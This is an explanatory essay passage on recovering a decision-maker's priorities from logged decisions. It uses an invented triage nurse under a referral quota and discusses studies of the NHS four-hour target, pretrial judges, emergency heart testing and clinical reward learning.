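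The study shows that an analyst can sometimes measure pressure even when every decision in the log was made under it, provided that the pressure is much stronger for some cases than for others. The analyst could look for similar bunching in a triage log, such as many calls that end just before a time limit. This design measures only the immediate effect of the deadline, not changes that affect every patient, such as the new computer systems that hospitals introduced to meet the target.

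### Whose priorities the analyst should recover

Removing the effect of pressure makes sense if the operator's own priorities are the right ones to use. But a rule may protect people the operator doesn't see. Suppose the triage service set its quota because walk-in patients need the same appointments. The nurse never speaks to them, so she may underestimate how much they need one. If the full loss to all patients is 2.5 rather than 1.5, the quota corrects her priorities, and an analyst who removes its effect recovers the wrong ones.

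A decision aid using the nurse's own ratio of 2 would recommend an appointment once the chance that a caller was high risk passed 50%. With the quota included, the ratio is 1.2 and the aid would recommend one only above 83%, so callers between the two thresholds would miss out on a recommendation.

The four-hour target distorted decisions but still helped patients. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it reduced deaths within 30 days by 14% among the patients it affected. They had doubted that emergency staff would give the best possible care without outside pressure, because hospitals weren't paid for shorter waits and doctors might not know the full consequences of a delay. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in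 2012–13. Each year of healthy life gained cost between £20,000 and £30,000, in line with treatments that the health service routinely funds.

An analyst should remove only some of the target's influence from these doctors' decisions. Removing all of it would yield priorities that let patients wait longer. Gruber and colleagues found that deaths fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, while the groups with more extra admissions did no better. A VoxEU column on the study cautions that these comparisons between groups aren't causal. If they nevertheless point to the real causes, a decision aid should preserve the doctors' urgency but leave out the admissions they made to meet the target.

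The same reasoning applies to liability. A decision aid should leave out the nurse's fear of a lawsuit, as the first section explained, but it should include the harm to patients that the law is meant to prevent. The analyst should give that harm a weight the service can justify, which may be higher or lower than the weight implied by the nurse's fear.

The purpose of the work therefore determines what to do with the quota:

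| Purpose | Treatment of the quota | Ratio to use |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting decisions while the quota continues | Leave it in the cost of an appointment | 1.2 |
| Forecasting decisions after it ends | Estimate it separately and remove it | 2 |
| Auditing the nurse's priorities | Estimate it separately and remove it | 2 |
| Auditing the quota | Report its effect on referrals | None needed |
| Building a decision aid | Include as much of it as patients' interests justify | Depends on that judgment |

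An audit would find that the quota prevents about 125 referrals in every thousand calls, including about 40 for high-risk callers. Whether the quota is justified depends on who gets those appointments instead, which the triage log doesn't record.

The analyst shouldn't decide alone which interests count in a decision aid. The service can explain why it set the quota, the nurses can describe what it makes them do, and patients bear the consequences. The analyst can help by keeping *b* and *q* as separate numbers in the software. If the clinic later hires more staff and the reason for the quota disappears, the service can reduce *q* without re-estimating the nurse's priorities.

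## Deciding which decisions were mistakes, and checking the result

Anyone who builds a decision aid from the nurse's log has to choose which of her decisions it should imitate and which it should correct. Almost any priorities fit the log if the analyst assumes suitable biases, so the analyst needs a standard from outside the log to judge which decisions were mistakes.

The four standards can easily lead to different conclusions about a single call. Suppose that late one afternoon, under the referral quota, the nurse advises a high-risk caller to stay at home, and the caller recovers. Her advice was not unusual by the standard of peer agreement, because nurses with her priorities give it to 38% of high-risk callers under the quota. It looks like a mistake when compared with her own decisions under good conditions, because she refers 82% of high-risk callers when there is no quota. It was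 not a mistake judged by the outcome, but when she hears the recording a week later, she may say that she should have referred the caller.

### What economists count as a mistake

Economists meet this problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In 2008 John Beshears and colleagues distinguished revealed preferences, which explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They expected the two to differ most when people choose passively, face a complex choice, lack experience, are exposed to marketing, or trade off the present against the future. A nurse hired last month who gets an unfamiliar complaint meets at least two of these conditions. Beshears and colleagues recommended combining several kinds of evidence, including choices people had to make actively, choices they made after gaining experience, and what they say they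 want.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious standard in 2009. They separated the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the order of items on a menu, which may affect a choice but shouldn't affect anyone's view of which option is better. Under their standard, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the conditions.

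Read strictly, this standard can't identify any of the nurse's decisions as mistakes, because she sometimes gives either answer to either kind of caller. A looser version uses the answer she is more likely to give. She leaned towards referral when the chance of high risk was above 50% without the quota, and above 83% with it. Callers above 83% should therefore get an appointment and callers below 50% should not, but the standard doesn't determine the right answer for those in between.

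Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst narrow such gaps by discarding choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. He could discard the decisions of a nurse who was too exhausted to follow what callers told her. He couldn't discard the decisions she made under the quota on those grounds, because she understood the quota. To discard those, he would have to argue separately that the manager's count has no bearing on what is best for patients, and that claim may be false.

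Using only decisions made under good conditions also leaves the analyst with much less data. Suppose the analyst wants calls that the nurse took soon after a break, with a short queue, plenty of appointments left and no quota. If each condition holds for half of her calls, independently of the others, only about 62 calls in a thousand qualify. The 95% range for her ratio would widen from 1.7–2.3 to roughly 0.9–3.1.

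#### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems shouldn't aim at people's preferences at all, because preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and some values can't be measured on a single scale. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A triage aid would then follow a shared standard of good triage rather than any one nurse's weights.

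This objection is persuasive for a decision aid, because patients have a stake in it too. But the service would still need weights. Once appointments run short, a standard such as "refer anyone who may be seriously ill" must imply how many wasted appointments are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, and experienced nurses' decisions are useful evidence of a sensible number. The objection has less force against an audit, which only describes the nurse's priorities. But if she has values she can't compare, her choices between them may never settle on one ratio.

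### Agreement among peers

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, treat a decision as suspect when it departs from what most clinicians would do. They used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After sorting the patients' conditions into 200 groups, they followed four steps:

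1. Fit a reward to all the patients' stays with maximum entropy IRL.
2. For each decision, calculate how much expected reward the clinicians gave up by not choosing the best treatment under that reward.
3. Average these losses over each stay and discard the stays with the largest averages. The main results discard half of them.
4. Fit a new reward to the stays that remain.

They discard whole stays because they expect a stay with a few clear departures from the consensus to contain others that are harder to spot.

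Pruning changed the fitted reward. Among low-blood-pressure patients, the average level of one liver enzyme in the 25 groups with the lowest reward was about 400 units per litre before pruning and 813 after it, so the new reward gave its lowest values to groups with more severe liver damage. When Bovenzi and colleagues discarded half the stays at random in a separate run, the average rose only from 308 to 326. The recommended treatment also changed for some groups of patients, which shows that the two rewards differ by more than shaping, but not that the new one is closer to what the clinicians wanted.

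The discarded stays show little sign of worse care. Patients in them were no more likely to die in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Stays with large losses tended to end in conditions with a low reward, but that reward came from the same kind of model that ranked the stays. The ranking also uses only a patient's next condition, so it penalises a treatment that makes her worse for the first hour but better over the following week.

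Bovenzi and colleagues found that Black patients with low blood pressure would have benefited more from the consensus treatment than White patients, by 0.0098 on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. They interpret this difference as a sign of unequal care. They found no such differences for sepsis and suggest that its clearer treatment guidelines leave less room for bias.

#### When everyone makes the same mistake

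Peer agreement can't detect an influence that affects all the peers. If every nurse works under the same quota and has a fitted ratio of 1.2, discarding the most unusual nurses leaves the ratio at 1.2.

Pruning can even make the estimate worse. Suppose nine nurses work under the quota and a tenth, who has the same priorities, is exempt. The ratio estimated from their pooled log is 1.25. Only the tenth nurse's decisions reflect the nurses' priorities without the quota's influence. But she refers far more callers than the others, so pruning would remove her decisions and lower the ratio to 1.2.

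Short episodes cause a different problem. If the analyst treated each call as its own episode and discarded half of the invented nurse's thousand calls, he would lose all 182 in which she took the less likely action. The remaining calls would be perfectly consistent, so any ratio above 1 would fit them. Choice noise is part of the evidence for her weights, so he should prune only long episodes and check how the ratio changes with the share he discards.

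Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may not have a clear consensus and that a poor first fit could lead the method to discard good decisions. They suggest repeating the first fit from different starting points and discarding only the stays that always rank near the bottom. That would help with an unstable fit, but a shared quota would still affect every repetition.

### Testing decisions against outcomes

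An operator whose decisions turn out badly may have misjudged the cases, or she may have wanted something the analyst didn't measure. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) works out when outcomes can distinguish these explanations, even if the operator knew things that nobody recorded.

Suppose the triage service follows up every caller to find out who needed an appointment. Of the callers with chest pain whom a nurse advised to stay at home, 30% needed one. Of the callers with a fever whom she referred, only 10% did. If she refers callers whenever their chance of needing an appointment passes some threshold, and judges that chance correctly on average, then her threshold must be at least 30% to fit the first figure and at most 10% to fit the second. No threshold satisfies both, whatever she heard on the phone, so she must have misjudged some callers.

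Rambachan's main application is to judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting who would fail to appear in court. A judge's decisions fit accurate predictions only if

max μ₁(*x*₀, *x*₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(*x*₀, *x*₁).

Here μ₁ is the share of released defendants who failed to appear, and μ̄₀ is the highest plausible share of detained defendants who would have failed to appear if released. The comparison holds fixed *x*₀, the characteristics, such as age, that the judge may care about for their own sake. The maximum and minimum run over *x*₁, the characteristics that only help to predict the outcome.

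Rambachan proves that without two further assumptions, no set of decisions could fail the test. The first is that some characteristics affect only the prediction. If the nurse may care more about fevers than about chest pain, a separate threshold for each complaint explains the figures above. The second limits what the missing outcomes could have been, because nobody knows which detained defendants would have come to court.

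Lenient judges help to supply that limit when courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose the most lenient judges release 90% of a certain kind of defendant, and 20% of all such defendants they see are released and fail to appear. Even if the 10% they detained would all have failed to appear too, the total can't exceed 30%. A stricter judge releases 70% of similar defendants, and 12% of all those she sees are released and fail to appear. The same 30% limit applies to her cases, so at most another 18% can be among the 30% she detained, and μ̄₀ for her is 18/30, or 60%.

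#### Judges in New York

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013 (243,118 cases in total). It sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on other judges' cases. After a correction for testing many judges, between 20% and 32% of the judges failed, depending on whether the test allowed them to care about a defendant's race, age or type of charge.

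The judges who failed did too little to distinguish low-risk defendants from high-risk ones. Their clearest mistakes were all in the two lowest and two highest bands, and Rambachan and Ludwig found no violations when they tested only the middle bands. This suggests a limited role for a decision aid. Rambachan estimates that a statistical rule that replaced these judges' decisions only at the extremes would do at least as well as the judges, on a measure that weighs missed court appearances against detention. A rule that replaced all their decisions could do worse, depending on how much weight detention gets.

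The result depends heavily on which outcome the analyst counts. When Rambachan and Ludwig treated missing court and being arrested again as a single outcome, the share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64%. When they let judges weigh missed appearances, violent crimes and other crimes separately, it was again at least 20%. A judge who worries mainly about violence can look careless if the analyst treats every new arrest alike.

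In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had compared judges in the same court system with an algorithm that predicts risk. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. They recognised that judges might have goals missing from the outcome measure, such as avoiding racial disparities, and checked that the algorithm could also reduce those disparities and every category of crime. This makes it less likely that the judges were sacrificing accuracy for one of those goals, but it can't rule out goals that nobody thought to measure. Rambachan adds that comparing the algorithm with the judges as a group requires assuming that they all have the same preferences and private information. The newer test avoids this assumption by examining each judge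 separately.

#### What a pass or a failure means for priorities

If an operator passes the test, the results also give a range for her priorities. Suppose that, in every group of callers, at most 20% of those a nurse kept at home needed an appointment and at least 35% of those she referred did. Her threshold is then between 20% and 35%, so her ratio is between 2.9 and 5. This calculation doesn't require the softmax rule.

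However, the test can't separate her priorities from the effect of a quota. If a quota raises her threshold equally for every caller, her choices are still consistent with accurate predictions, so she passes, and the range reflects the combined effect of the quota and her priorities.

Choice noise causes the opposite problem. The invented nurse knows exactly who is high risk, but she would fail the test because she keeps some high-risk callers at home and refers some low-risk ones. A failure shows that her decisions don't fit accurate predictions combined with the assumed preferences. It doesn't show whether she misjudged the callers, chose inconsistently or cared about something else.

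Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, estimate how often decisions such as criminal verdicts are wrong when nobody can observe the mistakes. Their method also needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects one part of the model and not another. If that assumption is doubtful, they can use a weaker one, but it gives only bounds on the error rates.

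### Missed heart attacks

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) is the most thorough example of using outcomes to find mistakes. It covers 246,265 emergency department visits at one hospital, where doctors decided whom to test for a blocked heart artery. The researchers trained a model on some of the patients to predict whether a test would find a blockage, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions for the rest.

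Doctors tested many people who were very unlikely to benefit. The average test cost about $90,000 for each year of life it saved, but 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 by the same measure. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, including more than 60% of those in the highest band of predicted risk.

Doctors had information about the patients that the model lacked, so the second finding doesn't prove a mistake. If the model's predictions for the untested high-risk patients had been right, testing them would have found 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as doctors found among the patients they did test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered that implausible. When they added heart tracings, which the doctors had but the main model lacked, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients who had a tracing.

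They therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. In the highest band, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, while guidelines recommend considering a test at a risk of 2%. It seems unlikely that in most cases the doctors recognised the danger but thought the patient too frail to treat, because many of these patients didn't even get a heart tracing, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of a heart problem.

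The strongest evidence comes from comparing shifts, because some teams test more than others and which team a patient meets depends on when she arrives. Patients as a whole did no better on high-testing shifts, but high-risk patients were 32% less likely to die in the following year. Doctors on low-testing shifts had therefore skipped useful tests as well as wasteful ones.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. An analyst who fitted a reward to their decisions, assuming they judged risk correctly, would wrongly conclude that they cared more about patients with chest pain than about equally ill patients without it. A payment for each test could explain why doctors tested some patients unnecessarily, but not why they also failed to test others at higher risk.

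### Skill and preference

Two operators can also want the same thing and decide differently because one is better at judging cases. Suppose two nurses both consider getting a high-risk caller seen eight times as important as saving an appointment, so they refer anyone whose chance of being high risk is above one in eight. Each nurse's impression of a caller varies around an average that is higher for high-risk callers. The averages for high-risk and other callers are two standard deviations apart for the skilled nurse and one for the less skilled nurse. Both nurses know how reliable their impressions are.

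| | Skilled nurse | Less skilled nurse |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 8 | 8 |
| High-risk callers referred | 90% | 86% |
| Low-risk callers referred | 24% | 52% |
| All callers referred | 37% | 59% |
| Ratio from the plain softmax model | 2.9 | negative |

The less skilled nurse refers more callers because she can't safely rule out as many. The softmax model assumes that she knew each caller's risk, so her extra referrals look like a preference for using up appointments.

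The table also suggests how to detect a difference in skill. If two nurses with similar callers differed only in their thresholds, the one who referred more callers would miss fewer high-risk ones. Here, the nurse who refers more also misses more, so her judgment must be worse.

David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu used this reasoning in a 2022 study of radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospitals assigned the X-rays almost at random, and radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. The researchers estimated that skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. They also found that radiologists considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, which gave the less skilled ones a good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often.

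Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that the radiologists in this model know their judgment is imperfect and allow for it, whereas the emergency doctors in their own model don't realise they are making mistakes. In an audit, the threshold of a nurse who knows her limits reflects her priorities, but an overconfident nurse's threshold also reflects her overconfidence. The analyst can't tell from referral rates whether a nurse is overconfident, but he could ask her to estimate each caller's risk and compare her estimates with what happened.

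### Asking the operator

Interviews are a good way to find out which features belong in the model. A nurse might explain that she refers people who live alone because nobody will notice if they get worse. The analyst can then add living alone as a feature, or ask the service to start recording it. Interviews are less useful for measuring how much weight each feature carries. Bovenzi and colleagues think that interviews, like surveys, miss the implicit part of clinical decisions.

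Paired comparisons are easier for the nurse. The analyst describes two ways of running the same day and asks which she prefers. Suppose she would accept three extra appointments, but not five, to get two more high-risk callers seen. Her ratio is then between 1.5 and 2.5. Further comparisons would narrow the range, and the softmax rule can allow for the occasional inconsistent answer.

The comparisons can leave out the queue, the quota and the previous call, so a large gap between the nurse's answers and her fitted ratio is worth investigating. But her answers have no consequences, and she may give the ones she thinks a good nurse should give. The analyst could vary the wording and the order of the options, and question her without her manager present.

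#### Objectives from clinical notes

Asking about thousands of cases is slow. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) instead used discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model scored each summary from 1, for a patient who died after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline, to 5, for one who recovered well. It also rated how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

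Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to assign rewards to treatments in each situation. The method uses the same choice rule as reward models for language models and applies it to each stay's total reward. Pairs count more when their scores are further apart and their summaries are more relevant.

The learned reward reflected recovery better than a reward based only on survival. Its correlation with the number of days a patient spent without organ support was 0.48, compared with 0.38, though its link with survival was slightly weaker. When the researchers shuffled the scores between patients, the correlations almost disappeared, so the summaries seem to have supplied the information.

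It is less clear whose priorities the reward represents. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries and agreed with the language model about as closely (0.910, where 1 is perfect agreement) as with each other (0.917). But they all used the researchers' scale, which ranks any survival above any death. The agreement therefore shows that the model applied the scale as clinicians would, without showing whether they would have chosen it.

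Doctors also write discharge summaries after they know how the patient did. A summary may describe a good recovery after a poor decision, or a death that nobody could have prevented. Tan and colleagues found that patients did better when their treatment was closer to the recommendations of a program trained on the new reward, and the pattern held in a second group of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. They caution that this is an association. The program recommended relatively little treatment, so even after adjustment for how ill patients were at the start, its recommendations may have differed most from doctors' decisions for the patients who became sickest.

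### Checking the result before anyone relies on it

The analyst should first test the model on decisions he held back when fitting it. He should hold back whole shifts, preferably the latest ones, because neighbouring calls can share circumstances that make the test too easy. He should also compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple rule. Under the quota, a model that uses the nurse's referral rates predicts her decision correctly 86% of the time, but always predicting "self-care" would be correct 81% of the time.

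Poor predictions are a good reason to reject a model, but a model can predict well and still be wrong about the operator's priorities. For example, the explanations of the quota log with ratios of 1.2, 2 and 6 all have the same 86% accuracy.

The next check is to predict decisions after conditions change. The end of the quota would be the clearest test, but the manager may want to keep it. Suppose that evening clinics instead halve the nurse's own cost of an appointment while the quota stays the same. The three explanations now predict different referral rates:

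| Her own cost of an appointment before the clinics open | Effect of the quota | Ratio before the clinics open | High-risk callers referred afterwards | Low-risk callers referred afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 85.2% | 22.3% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 77.7% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 67.9% | 9.5% |

About 220 low-risk calls would give the analyst a four-in-five chance of distinguishing the first explanation from the second. He should write down the predictions before he sees the new calls, since any result is easy to explain afterwards. A wrong prediction won't show which assumption failed. The manager might also have relaxed the quota when the clinics opened.

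After that, the analyst should refit the model with each confounder included, first separately and then together. Suppose the nurse is under the quota and also has the earlier example's habit of repeating her last action. With enough calls, he would get these ratios:

| Calls used | Habit left out | Habit included |
|---|---|---|
| Under the quota | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| After the quota ends | 1.5 | 2 |

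A ratio of 0.9 would mean that she thought an appointment wasn't worthwhile even for a caller she knew to be high risk. Correcting for either influence alone still leaves a large error. If the ratio changes a lot when he adds a confounder, he should find out why before choosing a version, because an added term can also absorb a real priority. He should decide in advance which confounders to include, so that he can't pick the version with the most convenient answer.

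The report to the service should give a range of weights. For the original thousand calls, chance variation alone gives a ratio between 1.7 and 2.3. If outside influences might also have shifted the log-odds of every referral by up to 0.3 in either direction, the range widens to about 1.5–2.9. A decision aid that used the whole range would recommend referral when the chance that a caller is high risk is above 68% and self-care when it is below 34%, and leave the callers in between to the nurse.

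Finally, the nurses should review the result. They will find consequences easier to judge than weights, so the analyst could show them which callers would get the last ten appointments of the day at each end of the range. He could also play them recordings of calls that the model flagged as mistakes, mixed with ordinary calls, without telling them which are which. If they defend most of the flagged calls for reasons that the log doesn't record, the model is missing something. If they criticise the same calls that the model flagged, that is better evidence that those calls were mistakes, particularly when the reviewers work under a different manager. Nurses who share the quota may all have come to regard its effects as good practice, so some reviewers should come from a service without one.
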